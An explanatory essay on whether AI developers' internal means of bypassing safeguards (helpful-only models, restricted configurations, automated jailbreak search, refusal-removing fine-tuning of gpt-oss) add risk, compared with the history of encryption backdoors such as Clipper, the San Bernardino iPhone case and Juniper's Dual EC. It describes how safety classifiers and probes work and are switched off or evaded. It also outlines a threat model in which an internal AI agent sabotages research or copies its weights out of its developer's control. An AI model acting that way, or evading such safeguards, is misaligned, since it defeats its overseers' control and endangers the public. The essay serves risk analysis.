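# Do a developer's internal means of bypassing AI safeguards create risk beyond its released models?

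## What internal means of bypassing safeguards do AI developers have, and why?

A large language model is a computer program that answers requests with text, code or, increasingly, actions on a computer. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it through further training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

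A model that can repair a program can often attack it too, and one that can plan a laboratory experiment may be able to help with a biological weapon. Developers therefore add several kinds of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests (trained refusals). They run safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests or answers. They also set rules on who gets access to what.

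The same developers can bypass their own safeguards. They keep versions of their models without safeguards, can lift safeguards for chosen customers, and run software that searches for weaknesses in them. People disagree about whether these internal capabilities add any risk beyond that of the released models, and the answer depends partly on where each safeguard is located.

### Inside the weights and around them

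Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, while classifiers and access rules belong to the service that the developer builds around the model. A thief who copied the weights would therefore get the refusals but not the classifiers or access rules.

A developer can make two products from the same weights by changing the outer layers of safeguards, as Anthropic has done with its current models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 removes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

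Fable 5.1's extra cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then takes the probe's result into account in deciding whether to block the flagged exchange. Most interfaces send blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and Anthropic saw no need to report separate cyber scores for it. With these safeguards off, the same weights produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against known flaws in the Firefox browser, in a test set-up that left out some of the browser's usual defences.

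The trained refusals are a weaker barrier, but they still stop most harmful requests. Anthropic measured them with the classifiers off, using single harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. In Anthropic's own chat product, which includes a system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and some of the failures were answers that discouraged the harmful act but gave too much detail.

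Anthropic writes in one place that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" and in another that its safeguards are "more permissive". The second description is better, because Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests at about the same rate as other recent Claude models. It does so because the refusals are in the weights, and the weights are the same.

A classifier, by contrast, can be switched off without changing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which a flag meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for eleven months.

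The line between safeguards inside a model and those outside it is not always clear. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, that it trained an adjustable refusal boundary into the model, so that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A rule about what different users can get is therefore partly built into the weights. OpenAI describes adjusting the boundary only to make it stricter.

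### Four ways past the safeguards

A helpful-only version of a model is trained to assist with any request, without harmlessness training, so its weights differ from those of the released model. Anthropic keeps a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, though it found that this version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Developers also let outside testers use such versions. Anthropic has outside testers examine its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a helpful-only version of Astra.

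Mythos 5.1 is a restricted configuration, meaning that it has the same weights as a public model but the developer serves it to vetted users with some safeguards lifted. Making one requires no additional training. The arrangement goes back to June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together and described them as the same underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI has a similar scheme, with unrestricted access only for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lifts biology safeguards through one verification programme and plans to lift cyber safeguards through another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some outsiders, including firms that test cyber capabilities and certain early partners, get reduced safeguards even before a release.

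Anthropic also offers every enterprise customer some of the benefit of the less restricted configuration without direct access to it. Its Claude Security product, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for flaws and proposes patches for a person to review.

Developers also search for jailbreaks, inputs that get a safeguarded model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Much of this search is now automatic. Anthropic's automated attacker is a helpful-only model that can call the target up to 400 times, and each task ends with a check on whether the attack worked. OpenAI uses an automated attacker named GPT-Red both to test its models and to train them to resist attacks. Anthropic reports no jailbreak of critical severity against Fable 5.1, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, broad in effect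 and a large gain for the attacker. It calls jailbreaking the model's cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

A jailbreak found in this search is information that works on the public model, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. Misusing a helpful-only version or a restricted configuration, by contrast, requires access to something the developer controls.

Finally, a developer can tune a version of its model to be as harmful as possible, by removing refusals and trying to make the model better at the dangerous task. OpenAI tuned a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss this way before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025.

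### Why developers build them

Developers have means of bypassing safeguards mainly so they can measure what their models can do. A model that refuses to answer a test question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, so a developer who tests only the safeguarded model can't tell what it could do if somebody got past the safeguards.

OpenAI tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, which people usually learn through hands-on lab work. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, which matches the most common answers of human experts, as a warning line. Astra scored 63.33% (38 correct answers), but many of its misses were refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90.00% (54 correct answers), above the warning line.

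The adjusted figure is a rather crude upper bound, since it gives the model credit for questions it might have got wrong had it tried. A helpful-only version allows direct measurement. OpenAI used one in tests for its Critical threshold, the higher of the two danger levels in its risk policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete all the engineering work without human intervention. On a test of predicting how certain coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, against a warning line of 0.75. Refusals were therefore hiding very little of the model's ability on this test, which OpenAI could know only because it had a version without them.

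Anthropic gives the same reason. Its expert exercises and several of its automated biology tests were prone to what it calls "refusal-based underperformance", so it took some scores from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. This introduces a small error. Anthropic suspects that some flaws its testers noticed, such as overconfident plans and guessed figures, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the released model.

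Restricted configurations let developers serve vetted defenders without opening the model to everyone. Much security work looks the same whether a defender or an attacker requests it, so a classifier strict enough to stop attackers will also stop many defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1 blocks some benign work "out of an abundance of caution". Developers search for jailbreaks to find weaknesses before others do, and they use the attacks they find to train the next round of defences.

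### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Measuring a model's risks matters more when its weights will be released, because the developer can't take them back or put classifiers around copies that run on other people's machines. The only safeguards left are the model's trained refusals, and further training can remove those. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier open-weight releases had come with tests of how often the released version refused, even though a determined attacker would modify it. Working inside OpenAI, they therefore tried to build the most dangerous version they could.

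OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals from the larger of the two gpt-oss models, then tried to improve its abilities in biology and hacking. They compared the result with three open-weight models from other developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, using a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests.

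Tuning the model to remove refusals cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to near 0%, and the model could keep its general ability. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version scored above OpenAI's approximate human expert baseline.

Adding skill was harder than removing refusals. In biology, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In SecureBio's separate tests, it scored about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Most of the improvement came from the missing refusals and from better use of the web. On the hacking tests, the original model had never refused, and the training brought gains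 too small to distinguish from noise. Every model scored 0% on simulated computer networks when given no hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the tuned model did not reach High capability, the level below Critical, in either field. For biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. The finding contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss. OpenAI did not release the tuned versions.

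One reason for caution about these results is that OpenAI was testing its own product just before launch, though it brought in SecureBio for part of the biology. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. However, they did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, which understates what those models can do at their worst and overstates how much gpt-oss added.

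The comparison is also out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI judged that its most capable released models were still well below High in cybersecurity. By September 2026, it rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and treated it as High in biology. A worst-case version of a model like Astra would be far more dangerous to keep on a server than the one Wallace and colleagues made.

### Does it matter if nobody outside can use them?

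One answer is that a model can endanger the public from the moment it exists. The case for it is in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay of January 2025 from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR names three channels through which an unreleased model can do harm:

- **Theft.** Outsiders may steal the weights, or the secrets needed to build a similar model, and use them for harm.
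- **Misuse by staff.** Employees may turn the model to their own ends, ideological or practical, while nobody outside the company knows that it exists.
- **The model's own actions.** An AI agent at work inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to machines outside the company's control.

Testing a model just before its public release does little or nothing about any of these risks. METR notes that withdrawing a public model ends misuse by customers and stopping internal use ends the risk from that use, but the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist and are poorly guarded. METR compares AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anything leaves the building. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread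 internal use, secure their weights before training stronger models, and tell the public how they manage the risks.

METR's essay is an argument about what could happen, and METR gives no cases or rates for the three channels. METR discusses unreleased models in general and mentions helpful-only versions just once, in an example about image generators. The argument still extends easily to helpful-only versions for two of the channels, because someone who steals one has no refusals to remove and an employee who uses one meets none. The link is weaker for the model's own actions, because refusals are responses to users' requests, and it isn't obvious that removing them makes a model more likely to act on its own goals.

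The opposing view is that the risk comes from what a developer releases and how people use it. METR argues against this view but gives a fair account of the reasoning behind it: cars undergo crash tests and drugs undergo clinical trials before sale because the danger falls on the customer, and the same approach suits AI if most of its risks come from malicious users or mass adoption. METR says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and some of METR's own earlier work focus on testing before deployment. It also grants that such testing can prevent many harms, including the use of a public model for cybercrime.

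Wallace and colleagues come closest to quantifying this view. They try to estimate the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, which is the expected harm the release adds beyond what attackers could do without it. Their estimate leaves out the tuned version that OpenAI holds, though they never claim that version is harmless. The closest they come to addressing it is to ask whether publishing their account might teach attackers something. They judge that the benefit of openness outweighs this risk because they give only the outlines.

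A reasonable argument for leaving it out is that "uncensored" versions of several open-weight models were already public in 2025, so an attacker who wanted a model without refusals could download one. Another such version on OpenAI's servers gave that attacker no new ability. However, this argument holds only if the internal version stays internal and is not much more capable than what is already in circulation. The tuned gpt-oss met the capability condition, or very nearly did. A helpful-only version of Astra or Mythos 5.1 would not meet it if these models are well ahead of anything an attacker could download, as the developers' own test results suggest.

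Developers now take precautions against risks that don't depend on a model's release. OpenAI now states that its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards on Astra even for internal use, and it encrypts the model's saved copies. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These measures target the dangers METR described.

In each of METR's channels, though, the harm comes from the unreleased model itself. Neither METR nor the developers claim, as the boldest version of the first answer does, that the mere existence of a bypass makes every copy of a model less secure, including copies the bypass has never touched. That claim rests on a comparison with phones, and on the long-standing objection that a backdoor, a deliberate way past a product's security meant for one chosen party, leaves every phone of that make easier to break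 into.

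## What did the dispute over backdoors in phones establish?

The objection goes back to April 1993, when the Clinton administration proposed putting a backdoor into encrypted telephones. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme to make phone calls more private while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

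The immediate cause was a device AT&T announced in 1992 to encrypt calls made on ordinary telephones. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who was then starting out as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a different encryption system that police could get into. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to it, partly by agreeing to buy a significant quantity of the devices.

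### The Clipper chip

The new system ran on a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper. Its backdoor worked by key escrow, meaning the government kept copies of the keys. Every chip left the factory with a serial number and its own secret unit key. The government planned to split each unit key in two and give the halves to separate agencies, which the White House (1994) named as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury.

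When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a fresh session key to encrypt that one call. The chip also transmitted a 128-bit package, the Law Enforcement Access Field or LEAF, which contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum, which is a short number computed from the session key and the rest of the package so that the receiving chip can detect tampering (16 bits)

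The chip encrypted the whole package with a "family key" that all the chips shared. To listen in, police would record the call, decrypt the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. They would send that number to the two agencies with proof of their legal authority, and each agency would return its half of the unit key. Police would then combine the halves to decrypt the session key, and use that to decrypt the call.

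An official text circulated by Mike Godwin (1994) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation defended splitting each key between two agencies on the grounds that half a key is no more useful than none. That is correct, so a thief would have had to rob both agencies. However, a chip's unit key never changed, so anyone who obtained it once could decrypt that phone's other calls, including old recordings.

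The scheme also had to stop people from using the strong encryption without sending a valid LEAF. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, tested a prototype card from the NSA and found that the scheme could not do this. The receiving chip lacked the sender's unit key, so it could not check that the session key inside the LEAF was the right one. It could check only the checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A sender could therefore try random LEAFs on his own card until one passed. At about 38 milliseconds a try, this took 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards in parallel. The receiving chip would accept the false LEAF and decrypt the message as usual, but police who decrypted the LEAF would find random bits.

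This flaw hurt only the wiretappers. Blaze wrote that none of his methods let an attacker read anyone's messages, and that in some sense they made users safer by removing the LEAF as a point of attack. The most famous failure of a phone backdoor is therefore evidence that a backdoor is hard to enforce against people who control their own devices, not that backdoors give strangers access.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released in June 1994, made the first half of this point in the government's defence. It added that the method was too slow for live calls (28 minutes, in the draft NIST had read) and that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a product without escrow. NIST also wrote that government researchers had known a user could defeat the access feature with enough time and trouble, and had accepted this. The concession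 was awkward because the people with most to hide would be the most willing to take the trouble. In 1995 Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* described further attacks on Clipper, including one fast enough for live calls. That attack evaded the escrow by attaching the LEAF from one device to messages from another.

Blaze considered several repairs, but each had a drawback. A longer checksum would have required redesigning many of the chips and products. Slower checking would have delayed honest callers as well. Chips that destroyed themselves after receiving too many bad packages would have let a vandal disable a phone by injecting noise into the line.

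Clipper was defunct by 1996, and AT&T was the only company that had built a full product around it. In his 2011 account, Blaze doubts that a sounder design would have saved it. He reasons that the growing database of unit keys would have been a very attractive target, and that special hardware was expensive when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. His point about the database remains a prediction, because the programme ended before anyone could learn how well the two agencies would have guarded the keys.

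Blaze also questions whether police needed the backdoor. Official figures for the year before he wrote list 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. These figures cover live interception, though, and the dispute later moved to locked phones.

### "Keys Under Doormats"

Officials tried other forms of escrow through the 1990s. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the technical risks and costs of such systems in general. By the end of the decade, the government had given up on them. The argument returned in 2014, when Apple changed the iPhone's encryption so that the company could no longer extract data from a locked phone for police. The FBI asked for a way to get into locked phones. In July 2015, the eleven people who wrote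 the 1997 report and four others responded with *Keys Under Doormats*.

The group had three main technical objections. First, good messaging systems use a key briefly and then destroy it, so that someone who breaks in later can't read old messages, but police access would require somebody to keep the keys. Second, an access mechanism would make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Outsiders would find the mechanism especially hard to test because police would use it in secret. Third, whoever held the keys would become a target, since a single theft could expose a great many people. The group also asked which governments would get access to a phone made in one country, sold in a second and carried into a third.

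The objection about destroying keys is strong for messages in transit but weak for a locked phone, which has to keep a working key for as long as its owner wants to read what is stored on it. The objection about targets applies wherever one secret opens many devices. The objection about complexity is a general expectation from experience, and its importance depends on the design. The group had no specific design to test because the FBI had not published one, and they asked officials to produce technical requirements that outsiders could examine.

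### What the FBI asked Apple to build

The FBI's next request was more specific and concerned an iPhone 5c recovered after an attack in San Bernardino, California. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people there and later died in a shootout with police. One of them had used the phone for work. Its four-digit passcode had only 10,000 possibilities, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses and imposed growing delays between attempts.

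The FBI could not copy the data to a faster computer and guess there. The phone's encryption key depends on both the passcode and a secret number built into its processor, so the guessing had to happen on the phone itself. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to provide software that would do three things:

- bypass or disable the automatic erase
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection, instead of by hand
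- add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself imposed

The hardware needed about 80 milliseconds for each guess, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 codes in under 14 minutes. The same software would have been much less effective against a long passcode. Apple estimated that trying every six-character combination of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five years.

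People outside Apple might have been able to write such software, but they could not have made the phone run it. When an iPhone starts up, it checks its system software for a digital signature that can only be made with Apple's signing key, a secret that Apple uses to mark software as genuine. Any change to the software after Apple has signed it makes the signature invalid.

The government relied on this check to argue that the tool would be safe. Pym's order allowed Apple to write the phone's unique identifier into the software so that it would load only on that phone. Replacing the identifier with another phone's would break the signature. The Justice Department added on February 19 that Apple could keep the phone and the software on its own premises while the FBI sent in passcode guesses over a remote connection. Apple could then remove and destroy the software.

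### Would the tool have endangered other phones?

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, warned customers in an open letter that the technique, once created, could be used on any number of devices. This warning is wrong if it means that a stolen copy would open other phones. A thief could have run the signed software only on the phone the FBI already had, and could not have run the unsigned code on any iPhone.

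Apple had a better version of the argument, about what Apple itself could do once it had built the tool. It told the court that building the first one would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. After that, adapting it to another phone would mostly mean inserting a new identifier and signing the software again. Apple would have to either destroy the tool and rebuild it for each order, or keep it and protect it from thieves and dishonest staff. Apple could also point to cases in which secret hacking tools had escaped their owners' control.

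The reply was that Apple already held the dangerous capability. Someone who stole its signing key, and had either its source code or the skill to work without it, could make the same tool for any phone of this kind, even if Apple had never made one. The Justice Department came close to saying this in a footnote to its March 10, 2016 filing. It wrote that the FBI could not alter the phone's software without Apple's source code and signing key. It said it had not demanded them because it thought Apple would like that even less, but that it would take them if Apple preferred.

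The reply seems right for a single order. The tool would have saved a thief who already had the signing key a few weeks of skilled work, a small benefit compared with having the key. But the reply depends on the key staying equally safe no matter how often Apple uses it.

Susan Landau, a security researcher then at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, disputed this assumption in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee on March 1, 2016. She accepted that Apple could keep control of the software and tie it to one phone, but she worried about what would happen when police forces across the country made the same request. Apple signs new system software fairly rarely, so a small group of trusted people can examine each release closely. If Apple also had to sign an unlocking tool for every phone covered by a court order, signing would become routine and involve more people working under more time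 pressure. A forged request or a corrupt employee would then be more likely to get the tool signed for a phone that no court order covered.

Landau's argument is plausible even though Apple's servers already approve software for individual iPhones automatically and on a huge scale, each time a customer installs an update. Those approvals cover software that Apple has checked and is happy for everyone to run, so approving an update twice by mistake does no harm, whereas one mistaken signature on an unlocking tool opens somebody's phone. Nobody has measured how much the risk would grow, and the increase would depend heavily on how many orders arrived.

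The dispute over precedent was about how many orders would follow. The Justice Department said it was asking about one phone. Apple replied that if a court could make it write this software, a court could also make it write other software, such as code to switch on a phone's microphone for surveillance. The facts favoured Apple at least on the narrower point that more requests to unlock phones would follow. In 2015 and 2016, Apple objected to or challenged at least 11 orders from federal courts. Most of them sought data that Apple could already extract from older phones, but a few would have required new software. Manhattan's district attorney, Cyrus Vance, told the same committee hearing that his office held many locked iPhones it wanted opened, and the FBI's director, James Comey, acknowledged there that the case could set a precedent.

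The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. It cited a 1977 Supreme Court decision that required a telephone company to help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. Apple answered that the telephone company already collected such information as part of its business, while Apple would have to create something that did not exist.

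### How the case ended

No appeal court ruled on the dispute. On March 21, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because a third party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it announced that the FBI had unlocked the phone, and it withdrew its case. In Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had ruled on February 29 that the government could not use the All Writs Act to force Apple to unlock a different iPhone in a drug case. The government appealed, then dropped that case too in April, saying someone had given it the passcode. The two magistrate judges had therefore reached opposite conclusions, and Pym had issued her order before hearing Apple's objections.

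The outcome weakened the FBI's claim that only Apple could help. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI's phone-forensics unit had not asked a sister unit that worked with outside suppliers for help until days before the government went to court. By then, the report said, one supplier was most of the way to a solution. Comey indicated that the method had cost more than $1.3 million. It worked only on the iPhone 5c and older models without a fingerprint sensor.

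The dispute's ending shouldn't reassure Apple's supporters much either. The phone could be broken into without the signing key, through a flaw that other phones shared. The FBI had not bought the rights to the technical details, so it could not tell Apple what to fix. By 2020, at least 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had tools to get into locked phones. Refusing to build backdoors does not prevent such attacks, and other owners remain exposed until the maker finds and fixes the flaw.

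### Ozzie's vault

If Apple can protect a signing key, it might also be able to protect a key for police access. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, based a proposal on this idea, which *Wired* described in April 2018. The phone's maker would create a public key, which can only lock data, and a matching private key, which can unlock it. It would put the public key in every phone and keep the private key in a vault at its headquarters. Each phone would store a copy of its own passcode, locked with the public key.

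Police who had seized a phone and obtained a warrant would read the encrypted passcode off the phone and send it to the maker. The maker would check the warrant, decrypt the passcode in its vault and send it back. Opening the phone this way would also permanently freeze it, so that police could not alter its contents and the owner would notice the access.

The design avoids some of Clipper's problems. It can't be used to tap live calls, and a thief who stole the private key would still need to physically obtain each phone. But unlike the FBI's request to Apple, it would put the access mechanism in every phone in advance, and the same private key would work on all of them.

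Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, objected that the comparison with signing keys was misleading. Under the plan, staff would have to use the vault constantly to answer requests from police forces of every size, while a signing key can stay locked away most of the time. Landau made the same point. Green also doubted that makers could build a freezing mechanism that nobody would defeat, given how often hackers had broken the tamper-resistant parts of phones.

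Another computer scientist, Eran Tromer, found a more specific flaw. Someone could build a fake phone that passed on the encrypted passcode of a real one. Police trying to unlock the fake phone would then unknowingly obtain the passcode for the real one. Steven Bellovin, Blaze, Dan Boneh, Landau and Ronald Rivest described this attack in the online magazine *Ars Technica* in May 2018 as an example of how easily such designs go wrong. An experienced engineer had missed the flaw, which supports the prediction about complexity in *Keys Under Doormats*. But the flaw might be repairable, and one flaw in an early proposal doesn't prove that no version could work.

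### Britain's notice to Apple

The dispute then moved to data that phones send to Apple's servers. In January 2025 Britain's Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice. Such an order, made under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, can require a company to change its service so that the authorities can access data. Apple offered an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that encrypts most of what customers keep on iCloud, its online storage service, so that even Apple can't read it.

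The notice was secret, so the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, had to work from "assumed facts" that the government neither confirmed nor denied. In April 2025, in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the tribunal had refused to hide the bare fact that Apple was suing. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on the assumed facts, Apple had to maintain the ability to disclose backup data from iCloud users anywhere in the world. The notice did not allow bulk surveillance, and investigators would still need warrants aimed at particular people, organisations or premises.

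Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from Britain. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of data there now have Apple's standard protection, under which Apple holds the keys and can answer valid legal requests. iMessage messages and FaceTime calls remain end-to-end encrypted, meaning only the people communicating hold the keys. Advanced Data Protection is still available in other countries.

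People briefed on the matter told the *Financial Times* that, after American objections, the Home Office issued a narrower notice in September 2025 covering only British users. Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International warns in City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups* that if Apple "breaks end-to-end encryption for the UK, it breaks it for everyone".

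Apple's response shows that this is too broad. By removing the setting in one country, Apple made British customers' data easier for the authorities to obtain while other customers kept their protection. Palow's warning is more convincing for a design in which Apple kept offering end-to-end encryption but built a hidden way through it. The same software runs on iPhones everywhere, so code that could release a British customer's keys might well be on other phones too, and an attacker might find a way to trigger it. The extent of the danger would depend on how Apple built it. The worldwide reach of the January notice, by contrast, came from the legal order and would have applied whatever design Apple chose.

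Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge, and that a separate case from Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals was expected to continue. Liberty (2026) announced on August 4 that Apple had brought a second complaint. On November 19, in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges ruled on whether the government could keep refusing to confirm that it had served a notice.

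The judges decided that the UK government could not keep the existence of its notice to Apple secret. The government had argued that confirming the notice would damage national security, but the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The notice's contents stay secret for now. In a statement quoted in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*, the government said only that Apple had been lawfully helping the police and intelligence agencies for several years.

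The ruling doesn't require the government to withdraw the notice, and British customers still can't use Advanced Data Protection, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and the other is whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

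### Engineering claims and legal claims

Anyone who knows the design of an access mechanism can work out whether a particular secret opens one phone or all of them. Clipper's database and Ozzie's vault would each have put a great many phones at risk from a theft in one or two places. The software the FBI wanted from Apple would not have, because its signature tied it to a single phone. Engineers can also judge whether an access mechanism adds flaws, and they found some in both Clipper and Ozzie's design.

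Law and politics determine whether a government may order a company to build a way to bypass its own security, and whether one such order leads to many more. The San Bernardino case left both questions open in the United States, and the British tribunal has yet to rule on the limits of the power to issue notices. Apple's predictions about future orders were reasonable given how many requests were already waiting, but they concerned what courts and prosecutors would do, so no fact about iPhones could have confirmed them.

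Landau's argument depends on both kinds of claim. If the courts had allowed only one order, Apple would have signed one additional piece of software, with little risk to other iPhone owners. With hundreds of orders a year, the key that protects every iPhone would have been exposed to error and fraud each time, even if each tool worked on only one phone.

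## How often have secret bypass tools escaped their owners?

In the San Bernardino case, Apple argued that nobody could count on keeping an unlocking tool secret. That is partly a claim about what usually happens to such tools, and there is now enough history to check it.

Outsiders have gained secret means of access in three ways. Some took over an access point that a manufacturer had built into its product. Others stole or bought a tool that an agency or company was keeping to itself. Still others independently found the flaw that such a tool exploited.

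### Taking over a built-in access point

Modern telephone exchanges include software for court-ordered wiretaps, and in Greece someone used it to eavesdrop on the government. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, used exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. In Ericsson's wiretap system, software in the exchange copied a suspect's calls and sent the copies to the police, while a separate management program recorded each court order that staff entered. An auditor could compare the active taps with the recorded orders, and a tap without an order was a good sign of an intruder. An upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying software, which worked without the management program. Vodafone had not bought that program, so it had no easy way to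 notice anyone using the wiretap.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders added their own software to three exchanges. This software altered 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code, started the copying software without leaving the usual records, and sent the copied calls to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, his wife, and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice.

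Vodafone learned of the rogue software by accident. On January 24, 2005, an exchange began reporting that text messages had not arrived, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson told the company about the software on March 4. Four days later, Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal, a decision that may have helped the intruders escape. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible for the intrusion.

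The case shows that outsiders can take over an access point even when its owner has never used it. It is less clear how much the built-in wiretap mattered. People skilled enough to rewrite the software of a running telephone exchange might have written their own copying function. The existing one saved them that work, and the missing management program made them much harder to catch.

In December 2015, the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which businesses used to send encrypted traffic between offices. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) reverse-engineered the software and confirmed two separate weaknesses. One was an ordinary backdoor that let an intruder log in as an administrator. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt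 recorded traffic without accessing the device.

The second weakness was in how ScreenOS generated random numbers. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict, and ScreenOS produced them with a method called Dual EC, which the NSA had helped make an American standard. Dual EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step, it multiplies Q by a secret number s and releases most of the digits of the result as its output. It then multiplies P by s to get the next secret number.

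The method fails if someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take one output, fill in its missing digits by trial and error to recover sQ, and multiply by d. The result is sP, which gives the next secret number and therefore every later output. Anyone who chooses Q can choose it so that they know d.

The intruders replaced Juniper's Q by changing only a few constants. The firewalls kept working normally, and the change went unnoticed for about three years. Nobody outside Juniper knows whether anyone held the secret d that matched the original Q. Even if someone did, the intruders could substitute a Q whose d they knew, so storing the original d carefully would not have prevented the attack.

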